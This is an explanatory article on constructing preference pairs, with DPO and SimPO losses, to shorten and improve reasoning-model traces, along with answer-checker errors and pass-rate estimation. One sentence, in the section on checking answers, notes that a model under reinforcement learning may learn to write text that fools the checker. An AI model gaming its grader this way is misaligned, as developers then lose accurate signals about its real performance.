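# Building preference data to reduce overthinking and confident error in reasoning models

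## Overthinking, premature confidence and preference pairs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach well known in 2024, and open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ followed. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers mostly train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, so the training doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning. Long traces help on hard problems but take more time and money to produce. Many also go wrong in recognisable ways: the model continues long after it has the answer, or settles on an answer before the working can affect it.

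One remedy is to train the model on comparisons between its own outputs. Researchers sample several traces for the same question and mark one as better than another, so nobody has to write an example solution. Most of the experiments use open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. It is unclear how well the results generalize to other models and tasks.

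### Four ways for a trace to go wrong

Overthinking means continuing to reason after the trace already contains enough to give the correct answer. The standard example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, in which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3. The model had the answer by token 39 but continued to token 901, writing 13 separate solutions in total and trying binary and Roman numerals along the way. On three sets of school mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. (Their later conference slides give a lower figure, more than 85%.) *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports substantial overthinking in all six models it covers, on science and programming questions as well as mathematics.

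Some surplus reasoning only wastes tokens. In other cases the model reaches the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, which *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) classifies separately as "harmful" overthinking. *DyCon* (2026) used a judge model to find the first step with the correct answer in three models' traces, and the median fell in the first third to half of the trace. Treating everything after that step as waste can overstate the problem, because the reasoning model lacked the judge's answer key, and without it a check can be recognized as redundant only after it has confirmed the result.

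Underthinking means stopping, or abandoning a promising line of reasoning, too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes QwQ-32B-Preview's attempt at a competition problem with two equations that resemble ellipses. The model found a sound approach within 411 tokens, dropped it, tried two dozen other ideas and ended with a guess at token 7,681. In the paper's tests, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one idea that could have led to the right answer. Underthinking can therefore occur in very long traces as well as in traces that are simply too short. Training a model to prefer longer traces might help when traces are too short, but it could make switching between ideas worse.

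A prematurely confident model settles on an answer early in the trace, and the remaining reasoning does not change it. In one example from *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question was A. When the researchers cut the trace short at various points and asked for an immediate answer, at least 92% of the replies were A from the first chunk onwards. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes the text that follows such a commitment as rationalisation. Premature confidence is a fault of the reasoning, and the answer may still be right. On a commonsense benchmark, Gai and colleagues counted 2.8 times as many logical flaws in prematurely confident traces as in the rest, and a gap remained when they compared only traces with correct answers. On graduate-level science questions,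 the ratio was only 1.1.

A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability or without signalling doubt. For example, squaring to solve x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 produces two candidates, 1 and 5, but only 5 works when substituted back. A model that reports both without expressing doubt has made a confident error. Confident error overlaps with premature confidence, but they are not the same. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these mistakes, the model favoured the wrong option by the midpoint of the trace and continued to favour it until the end. In the others, it settled on the wrong option later.

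### Preference pairs and two losses

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The format comes from work on chat assistants, where people read two responses and picked the better one. For reasoning traces, a script can pick the better one, since it only has to check the answers and count the tokens.

To learn from such comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

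$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between the scores counts.

The older recipe fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They started from the usual goal, which is to maximise the reward while staying close to a frozen reference model. The best policy for that goal has a known form: the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a normalising constant Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

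$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply. But it depends only on the prompt, and so it cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d_w - d_l)\big], \qquad d_k = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)\big)$$

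𝔼 is the average over all the training pairs, x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. The letter k stands for w or l, so d_w and d_l are the rewards of the two responses, without the Z(x) term that cancelled. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to the whole response, and π_ref(y | x) is the frozen reference model's probability for the same text. The positive constant β comes from the original objective, where a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. Each training step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap between d_w and d_l, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster. Some researchers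 therefore add an NLL term, which raises the chosen response's probability directly.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and used the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(a_w - a_l - \gamma)\big], \qquad a_k = \frac{\beta}{|y_k|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

Now a_w and a_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, |y| is the number of tokens in response y, β only scales the reward, and γ is a positive margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues got good results in their chat experiments with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

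Length enters the two losses differently. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum with one term per token,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where y_i is the i-th token and y_{<i} everything before it. No term can be above zero, so a longer response tends to have a lower total. If one used the bare sum as the reward, then whenever the chosen response was the longer one, training would have to inflate its probability artificially to put it ahead. Meng and colleagues warn that this risks degenerate text.

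DPO avoids part of the problem because it subtracts the reference model's sum for the same response. At the start of training the two sums are equal, so every response scores zero, whatever its length. After that, each token adds its own change to the total. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.001, a 1,000-token trace gains 1 and a 6,000-token trace gains 6 (before multiplying by β), whereas under SimPO's average both gain 0.001. DPO also gives every token in a pair the same weight, while SimPO divides by length, so each token of a 1,000-token trace gets six times the weight of a token in a 6,000-token one. This may hardly matter for chat replies of similar length, but it would matter for pairs built on length differences. Experiments are needed to show which loss does better on such pairs.

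### The possible pairs

Nothing in either formula refers to correctness or brevity. They enter only through the decision about which trace to label as chosen. With two traces of unequal length, each right or wrong, the usual options are these:

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Habit it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-correct | Shorter, correct | Longer, correct | Overthinking |
| Incorrect-incorrect | Longer, incorrect | Shorter, incorrect | Underthinking, in the sense of stopping too soon on questions the model gets wrong |
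| Correct-incorrect, right answer shorter | Shorter, correct | Longer, incorrect | Errors that come with long, fruitless searching |
| Correct-incorrect, right answer longer | Longer, correct | Shorter, incorrect | Hasty wrong answers, including confident errors |

Actual training sets mix these kinds of pairs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) describes one earlier design that takes the shortest correct trace as chosen and pairs it with both the longest and the shortest incorrect ones. Another design combines the top two rows of the table. Su and colleagues used a cruder method that needs no answer key. They sampled two traces per question and always preferred the shorter, whether or not it was correct.

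The incorrect-incorrect pair differs from the other pairs because it trains the model to prefer a wrong answer with longer working. The rationale is that more reasoning would help on questions the model fails. At first sight, the data contradict this.

### Length and correctness in sampled traces

When a model answers the same question many times, its wrong traces are usually longer than its right ones. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept only the problems that had both right and wrong responses. On average, the wrong traces were 5,541 tokens longer than the right ones for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B version. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same tendency for Qwen3-8B on three datasets, though it does not limit the comparison to traces answering the same question.

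Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, turned the pattern into a selection rule. They sampled 20 traces per question from four open models of 32 to 670 billion parameters, then compared accuracy using the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each question. The paper reports that the shortest traces were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. That figure is a difference in percentage points and comes from one model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which averaged 63.4% with its shortest traces and 28.9% with its longest on three mathematics competitions. For the other three models, the gap was between 14 and 24 points. The comparison left out traces that hit the length limit, so runaway loops can't explain the result. There were exceptions, such as QwQ-32B on one of the competitions, where it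 scored 66.7% with its shortest traces and 72.3% with random ones.

The relation between trace length and accuracy is also nonlinear. Su and colleagues ranked ten samples per question by length for two 1.5B models. In most cases, accuracy rose slightly with length at first and then fell. One model did best with its second-shortest trace on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and with its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The effect of length also varies by model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a MATH subset drops from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in the longest tenth of its traces, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scores 84.4% in its longest tenth, a few points below its best.

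The data don't show that shortening a trace makes it more likely to be right. Hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, which confounds comparisons across questions. Comparing traces for a single question removes that confounder, but an early mistake can still cause both the length and the wrong answer. For example, a model that misreads a condition in its third line will run into contradictions, back up and try again, and probably still get the answer wrong. A shorter trace with the same misreading would be just as wrong.

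*Re²* (2026) offers evidence for this account. With 128 samples per problem, length and accuracy were negatively correlated even within individual problems, and in the cases it examined, the longer traces typically followed from critical early mistakes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tested the link more directly by comparing traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used. The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B and about zero when the plan was held fixed.

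A trace's content seems to matter more than its length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) finds more recomputation and self-contradiction in incorrect traces than in correct ones of similar length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that, across ten models, the share of steps in failed branches predicts correctness better than length does, and that deleting the failed branches raises accuracy substantially. Shortening a trace can therefore help when it removes failed branches.

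Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten QwQ-32B traces for each. The average mathematics score was 57.9% with the shortest traces, 56.0% with the longest and 56.3% with random ones. Training on the shortest traces rather than the longest therefore added about 2 points, far less than the 14 points QwQ-32B itself gained when its shortest trace was picked over its longest at answer time. This was ordinary fine-tuning, so it is only a rough guide to preference training, but it suggests that training on short traces may recover only a small part of that gap.

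The right length also varies from question to question. When Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics questions into thirds by difficulty, the Nemotron model's correct traces averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 12,400 on the hardest. On the hardest third of the science questions, the difference in length between correct and incorrect traces nearly disappeared.

Models only partly adjust to this. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the mismatch as a general failing, with disproportionately long chains on simple problems and inadequate reasoning on complex ones. The evidence for overthinking on simple problems is good. Chen and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote more separate solutions per response on the easiest MATH problems (3.7) than on the hardest (3.0), even though total length rose with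 difficulty.

The evidence that models think too little on hard questions is weaker. Su and colleagues compared two models on MATH questions that at least one of them had failed in all ten attempts. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview averaged 6,646 tokens on questions that it sometimes solved and the other model never did, but 5,846 on the harder questions that neither ever solved. The other model showed no such drop, and the comparison doesn't prove that more tokens would have led to correct answers on the failed questions.

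*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that, on questions a model sometimes gets right, accuracy peaked when traces were near or slightly below the average length of the correct ones, and fell when they were shorter or longer than that. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low at every length. This is a problem for incorrect-incorrect pairs, because they are the only pairs a trainer can build for a question with no correct samples.

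## Sampling, checking and selecting reasoning traces

Researchers build preference pairs for a reasoning model from questions with known answers, and typically end up with between a few hundred and about ten thousand pairs. Scripts do most of the sampling, checking and selecting, and some of their mistakes put the wrong trace on the chosen side.

### From questions to pairs

Researchers first sample several traces per question from the model they want to train. Because the traces are the model's own, training only has to make some existing habits more common and others rarer. This requires the model to produce short correct traces at least some of the time, and it generally does. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, sampled 16 traces for each of 1,389 questions from the MATH training set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B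 could reach over 90% accuracy with about 2,200 tokens, but its traces averaged about 7,000. The sampling temperature was 0.6. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the 16 traces for each question would be practically identical.

Next, a program extracts the final answer from each trace, usually from a box that the prompt asks for, compares it with the answer key and counts the trace's tokens. If c of the N traces are correct, the pass rate is c/N, which estimates how difficult the question is for that model. Hong and colleagues call a question easy if all 16 traces are right, difficult if none are, and medium otherwise. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), on turning questions into database queries, also calls a question trivial if all 16 traces are right. These labels depend on the model as well as the question. Hong and colleagues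 found 988 easy questions for the 7B model but only 488 for the 1.5B version, so anyone training a different model has to sample and label again.

The studies differ most in how they choose pairs from the labelled traces. Hong and colleagues kept only the easy questions and paired the shortest trace with the longest. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, scored each trace by its correctness and by its length relative to the question's target length, called the token length budget. For each question, they took the correct-correct pair and the incorrect-incorrect pair with the largest difference in score. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, first merged similar steps from different traces. They then used a correct trace as the rejected one only if it had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the chosen trace and at least five more steps.

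A minimum gap of this kind removes pairs in which the two traces hardly differ. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Locally*, whose method regrows the endings of traces, set the minimum at 300 tokens. Shen and colleagues dropped the 15% to 18% of pairs with the smallest score differences. When they kept every pair, the trained model's answers became barely shorter, and sometimes longer. They tuned this threshold on 100 questions from MATH-500, a 500-question benchmark on which they also report their results, so those results may be slightly flattering. (The paper is also inconsistent about which of its two models got 15% and which 18%.)

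Most studies also limit the number of pairs per question, because a question with many usable traces could otherwise dominate the training set. Shen and colleagues allow two pairs per question, and Yuan and colleagues allow three. Filters can leave fewer pairs than the limit allows. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions on a computer screen, allowed up to two pairs per input but produced 559 pairs from 880 inputs with five responses each. It skipped inputs without both a usable right response and a usable wrong one.

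| Study | Questions | Traces per question | Length cap in tokens | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (DAST) | MATH training set | 20 | 4,096 | 10,295 (7B model), 9,813 (32B model) |
| Hong and colleagues (LCPO) | 1,389 from MATH | 16 | 32,768 | About 400 |
| Pan and colleagues (ChainPrune) | 9,967 from MATH | 16 | 8,192 | Not reported |
| Yuan and colleagues (LoCo) | Mathematics set from an earlier study | 3, plus 8 new endings at each selected point | About 12,000 per ending | At most 3 per question |

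Hong and colleagues list 0.8k training samples for their own method and 20.6k for DAST. These figures count responses, so the number of pairs is half that, or about 400 for their method (50 training steps with eight pairs each) and about 10,300 for DAST. They also report 150,000 sampled traces for DAST, which would mean 7,500 questions with 20 traces each, but this doesn't fit DAST's own numbers. About 91% of its pairs for the 7B model, or roughly 9,400, are correct-correct. If each question can supply only one such pair, DAST would need at least that many questions.

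Either way, LCPO used far less data than DAST. Sampling took up most of LCPO's computing time, which Hong and colleagues estimate at about 10 hours in total on one A100 graphics processor for the 7B model, compared with 560 to 5,760 hours for three methods based on reinforcement learning. The comparison with DAST doesn't show how many pairs a method needs, because the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in the pairs they select.

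### An example with eight traces

The following invented example shows how much depends on selection. A model answers one question eight times with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Four traces are correct, with 600, 900, 1,400 and 2,500 tokens. The other four count as incorrect, with 500, 1,200, 3,000 and 4,096 tokens, and the last of these hit the cap before it reached an answer. The pass rate is 4/8, or 50%. Eight traces make 28 possible pairs:

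| Kind of pair | Chosen over rejected, by length in tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-correct | 600 over 900, 1,400 and 2,500; 900 over 1,400 and 2,500; 1,400 over 2,500 | 6 |
| Incorrect-incorrect | 4,096 over 3,000, 1,200 and 500; 3,000 over 1,200 and 500; 1,200 over 500 | 6 |
| Correct-incorrect, right answer shorter | 600 over 1,200, 3,000 and 4,096; 900 over 1,200, 3,000 and 4,096; 1,400 over 3,000 and 4,096; 2,500 over 3,000 and 4,096 | 10 |
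| Correct-incorrect, right answer longer | 600 over 500; 900 over 500; 1,400 over 500 and 1,200; 2,500 over 500 and 1,200 | 6 |

No study would use all 28 pairs. DAST's limit would leave at most two, one pair of correct traces and one pair of incorrect traces. Hong and colleagues would leave the question out of their main training set because it isn't easy. For a side experiment on medium questions, they paired the shortest correct trace with the longest incorrect one, which here would mean preferring the 600-token trace to the 4,096-token one.

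### Errors in checking answers

Most answer checkers are sets of hand-written rules for deciding whether two expressions are equal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right. But the checkers also rejected many right answers, such as 45° when the key had π/4. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, was 92% to 95% on MATH and 78% to 88% on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection.

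A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers graded the same rewritten answers. All the answers were mathematically identical to the key, but the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% depending on the configuration.

If a checker wrongly rejects 5% or 10% of right answers, those errors all fall among the answers marked incorrect, where they can make up a much larger share. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured that share in *TinyV*. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these rejected answers were right, and a manual check of 200 of those confirmed 199. The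 most common causes of wrong rejection were ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The paper's abstract misleadingly applies the 38% to model responses in general, but the wrongly rejected answers make up less than 9% of all responses.

Correct-correct pairs are fairly safe from checker errors, because nearly every answer the checker accepts is right, and a right answer that it marks wrong only means a missed pair. Errors do more harm in the other kinds of pairs. In the eight-trace example, suppose that the 500-token answer was right and the checker misread it. It appears in seven of the 28 pairs, always as the rejected trace. With the correct label it would be the chosen trace in all seven, because it would be both right and the shortest. A single misread answer can therefore train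 the model away from short, correct answers. In incorrect-incorrect pairs, the error can even reward overthinking, if both answers were actually right and training favours the longer one.

Checker errors also cluster by question. If the answer key has π/4 and the model always writes 45°, the checker rejects all 16 traces and a trivial question is classed as difficult. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on eight answers to the same question (0 would mean the errors are independent and 1 that they always occur together), though shared difficulty may explain part of it. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately hard problems, the rule-based checker gave 50% of the problems a pass rate of zero early in training, while language-model judges did so for only 35%. Three in ten of the problems that the rule-based checker marked as unsolved had at least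 one correct solution among eight attempts.

A second check by a language model can recover some of these answers. Huang and colleagues passed only the rejected answers to such a model. On Skywork-OR1, a small general-purpose reasoning model raised recall from 87.7% to 90.3%, but the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 98.8% to 95.4%. A model trained specifically for checking reached 97.6% recall, with 98.0% of accepted answers right. Such checkers vary a lot in quality, and Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained may also learn to write text that fools the checker. This is less of a worry when researchers sample all the traces before training begins, because the model gets no feedback from the checker while it writes them.

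Even a perfect answer checker does not assess the reasoning. A short trace may have reached the right answer by a lucky guess, and a rule that always picks the shortest correct trace will tend to favour such traces. Some pipelines therefore also score the quality of the reasoning.

### Traces cut off at the length cap

A trace that reaches the cap has no final answer, so the checker marks it as incorrect, even though it might have succeeded with a few hundred more tokens. Such traces can be common. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7B model that hit an 8K cap in about 40% of its responses at the start of training. DAST's cap of 4,096 tokens was probably also tight. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the same 7B model averages 4,039 tokens on MATH-500, so a sizeable share of its traces must exceed DAST's cap.

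Counting truncated traces as incorrect distorts the pass rate. A question that needs 5,000 tokens looks impossible under a cap of 4,096, even if the model can reliably solve it with more tokens. The cap also reduces the difference in length within correct-correct pairs, because the longest correct traces, which would have made the clearest rejected examples, are counted as incorrect.

Truncation affects incorrect-incorrect pairs the most. A truncated trace is always the longest in its group, so a rule that prefers the longer of two incorrect traces will choose it every time. In the example, the 4,096-token trace is the chosen response in three of the six incorrect-incorrect pairs. These pairs train the model to imitate a trace that never reaches an answer and that may contain sound reasoning or may be stuck in a loop. Shen and colleagues describe no step that removes such traces, whereas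 *Q-Reflector* requires both responses in a pair to be complete. That rule would leave 21 pairs in the example, three of them incorrect-incorrect.

Keeping truncated traces as rejected examples may make sense, at least when the aim is to save tokens. Reinforcement learning experiments give some guidance, though they penalise individual responses rather than compare pairs. *DAPO* (2025) warns that penalising truncated responses can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and tests leaving those responses out of the loss. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares the two options while raising the length cap in stages during training. Leaving truncated responses out helped when the cap was short, but at 32K tokens the model did better when they counted as failures. A plausible reason is that a trace cut off at 4,096 tokens may still be on course for a correct answer, while one unfinished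 after 32,000 usually isn't.

Training can impose a second cap on trace length that is easier to miss. Hong and colleagues sampled with a limit of 32,768 tokens but trained with a context of about 2,300. The chosen traces for their easy questions averaged 2,232 tokens, and the rejected ones were the longest of 16 samples, so most of the rejected traces can't have fitted. If the training software truncated them, the loss compared whole short traces with the openings of long ones.

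### How far to trust the pass rate

Even without checker errors or truncation, a pass rate from 16 or 20 samples is a rough estimate. If the model's true chance of solving a question is p, the standard error of the estimate from N samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For p = 0.5 and N = 16, the standard error of the pass rate is 12.5 percentage points, and halving it takes 64 samples. Estimates for very easy and very hard questions are unreliable too. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 traces are correct and the question is classed as easy (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). If it solves a question 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 traces is correct, and 20 samples only lower that to 36%. The "difficult" group therefore mixes questions the model can solve with questions it can't. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the pass rate needs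 many samples and separates very hard questions poorly, which is one reason they combine it with trace length.

The choice of pass-rate group affected length much more than accuracy when Hong and colleagues trained the 7B model separately on each group. Pairs from easy questions cut its average length on MATH-500 by 52%, those from medium questions by 42% and those from difficult ones by 26%. Accuracy was 91.4%, 91.8% and 92.0% respectively, compared with 92.2% before training, so the three groups differed by at most three questions out of 500. Hong and colleagues attribute the differences in length to the chosen traces, which were much shorter for easy questions (2,232 tokens on average, against more than 3,600 for the other two groups).

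That may be right, but the groups differed in several ways. The medium group used correct-incorrect pairs. The difficult group used incorrect-incorrect pairs with the shorter trace chosen, the reverse of the usual order. It also had only 52 questions, so it probably provided less training. The experiment does support the narrower point that easy questions alone are enough to shorten a model's traces considerably.

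### More samples and other measures of length

More samples make the pass rate more precise, but they do little to reduce the length of the shortest correct trace. If a question already has 16 correct traces, the next correct one has a 1 in 17 chance of being shorter than all of them. After 200, the chance is 1 in 201. Pan and colleagues found that hundreds of samples per question brought only marginal reductions in this length.

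Using the shortest possible trace may not be essential. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues used the shortest, fifth-shortest or tenth-shortest trace as the chosen one. After training, the 7B model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 2,170, 2,376 and 2,427 tokens respectively, down from 3,709, so even the tenth-shortest trace achieved most of the reduction. The choice mattered more on AIME 2024, a harder competition, where the averages fell from 7,346 tokens to 5,688, 6,471 and 6,576.

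Length so far means the number of tokens. It can also mean the number of reasoning steps, and the two measures often rank traces differently. Pan and colleagues give two solutions to 147 + 264 + 189 + 200, one with 242 tokens in 13 steps and the other with 348 tokens in 6 steps. For only 33.95% of their training questions did the correct trace with the fewest tokens also have the fewest steps. They call the result of selecting by tokens alone "pseudo-conciseness", meaning terse text that is still broken into many small steps.

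The figure is above the roughly 6% expected by chance for questions with 16 correct traces, so token count and step count are clearly related. Pan and colleagues count steps by splitting the text at blank lines, so a model can change its step count just by formatting its work differently.

Ties aside, their own selection rule always chooses the trace with the fewest tokens, and step count affects only the choice of rejected traces. The rule picks the trace with both the fewest tokens and the fewest steps if there is one. Otherwise, it considers the traces that no other trace beats on both measures and takes the one with the fewest tokens. The trace with the fewest tokens overall is always among these, because no other trace can beat it on tokens.

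## Pairs that prefer the shorter of two correct traces

In the eight-trace example, the correct-correct pair with the largest gap in length has the 600-token trace as chosen and the 2,500-token trace as rejected. Both are correct, so the model has to learn from their other differences. Pairing the 600-token trace with the 3,000-token incorrect one would also favour brevity, but it would then be unclear whether the model had learned to prefer shorter traces or correct ones.

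Preferring the shorter of two correct traces separates length from correctness but not from content. The extra 1,900 tokens in the longer trace might be repeated checks of a finished answer, a failed attempt that the model had to abandon, or wordy phrasing, and the pair discourages all three equally. The pair also doesn't penalise wrong answers, so any change in accuracy is a side effect.

### Cutting the trace after one check

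Chen and colleagues, who described the 2 + 3 example, built some of the first pairs of this kind. They sampled ten traces from QwQ-32B-Preview for each question in PRM12K, a mathematics training set, and discarded the incorrect ones. They used the longest remaining trace as the rejected one. They also tried rejecting the trace the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, which is closer to what a user would see. Rejecting the longest trace worked better, possibly because the contrast was clearer.

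Chen and colleagues tried using the shortest correct trace as the chosen response. These traces still contained 2.5 separate solutions on average, so they also tried cutting traces short. One version ended at the first correct solution. Another continued to the second correct solution, which often repeats the first method and so works as a check. A third kept later solutions only if they used a new method. The table shows the results of training the model on each version with SimPO.

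| Chosen trace | Average tokens in chosen trace | MATH-500 accuracy after training | MATH-500 tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest whole trace | 1,051 | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| Cut after first correct solution | 681 | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Cut after one further check | 879 | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Only solutions with new methods | 857 | 91.8% | 1,286 |

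Cutting traces at the first correct solution saved the most tokens but gave the lowest accuracy. Chen and colleagues had worried that such traces would return the model to a conventional one that never checks its work, and they settled on the version with one check. That version used 45% fewer tokens than the original model on MATH-500. On two sets of easier school problems, it used a little over half as many tokens as the original, with accuracy nearly unchanged on one and 1.2 points higher on the other.

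The case for keeping the check is plausible, but the measured gains are small. Out of 500 questions, the version with a check answered nine more correctly than the plain cut and five more than the new-methods version. Both cuts also rely on the answer key, which the trained model won't have when it decides where to stop.

In this experiment, the rejected traces seem to account for most of the shortening. Ordinary fine-tuning on the shortest traces, without rejected traces, shortened MATH-500 responses by only 2%. Training on pairs with the same chosen traces shortened them by 16% to 22%, depending on the loss.

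### Kimi k1.5 and the shortest whole trace

In January 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a simpler method for its model Kimi k1.5, which left the traces uncut. The company chose the shortest correct trace for each question and rejected correct traces that were about 1.5 times as long or more, along with incorrect traces that were longer than the chosen one. In the eight-trace example, the 600-token trace would be chosen in six pairs, three against correct traces (900, 1,400 and 2,500 tokens) and three against incorrect ones (1,200, 3,000 and 4,096 tokens).

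The recipe therefore mixes correct-correct and correct-incorrect pairs, but the chosen trace is always the shorter one. The 500-token incorrect trace is never used because it is shorter than the chosen trace. As a result, the pairs don't discourage short wrong answers, and a model could satisfy all of them just by writing less. Moonshot compared training on these pairs with three other ways of shortening Kimi's answers. Of the four, reinforcement learning with a length penalty gave the best accuracy for the tokens used.

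Pan and colleagues reran the recipe with DPO on two open models. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500, from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 90.5% to 86.9% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it fell from 31.3% to 17.0%, and the correct answers became half as long. The 1.5B model did better. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench didn't change, and it gained almost two points on two of the three competitions and lost less than one on the third.

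Much of the 7B model's drop in accuracy came from the way plain DPO used the pairs, not from the preference for short traces itself. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the chosen traces alone, it scored 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, slightly better than before training. When they kept the pairs but added an NLL term to the loss, accuracy recovered to 55.8% on AIME 2024 and 92.8% on MATH-500.

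Their fine-tuning result also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' result. Fine-tuning on the chosen traces shortened correct MATH-500 answers from 3,709 tokens to 1,891, while training on the pairs shortened them only to 2,777. The two studies used different models and amounts of training, so it is unclear how much the rejected trace adds.

### Pairs from questions the model always solves

Hong and colleagues made the selection stricter with LCPO, which uses only the easy questions, those the model solved in all 16 samples, and pairs the shortest trace with the longest. (The name comes from a new loss function that they designed for length preferences.)

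They gave two reasons for using easy questions. First, a model should keep exploring when a problem is difficult, so training should discourage long reasoning only on material the model has already mastered. Second, easy questions supply shorter chosen traces. Easy questions probably have another advantage, because the shortest correct trace is unlikely to be a lucky guess when all 16 traces are right but might well be one when only two are.

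The table shows accuracy and average length before and after training. The benchmarks are ordered roughly from easy to hard, judging by how much the original models wrote.

| Benchmark | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8 → 93.0 | 1,677 → 796 | 86.3 → 85.8 | 2,457 → 946 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 → 91.4 | 4,223 → 2,033 | 83.0 → 83.2 | 5,665 → 2,397 |
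| Minerva-Math | 36.8 → 39.0 | 5,926 → 2,079 | 26.8 → 27.2 | 7,211 → 2,596 |
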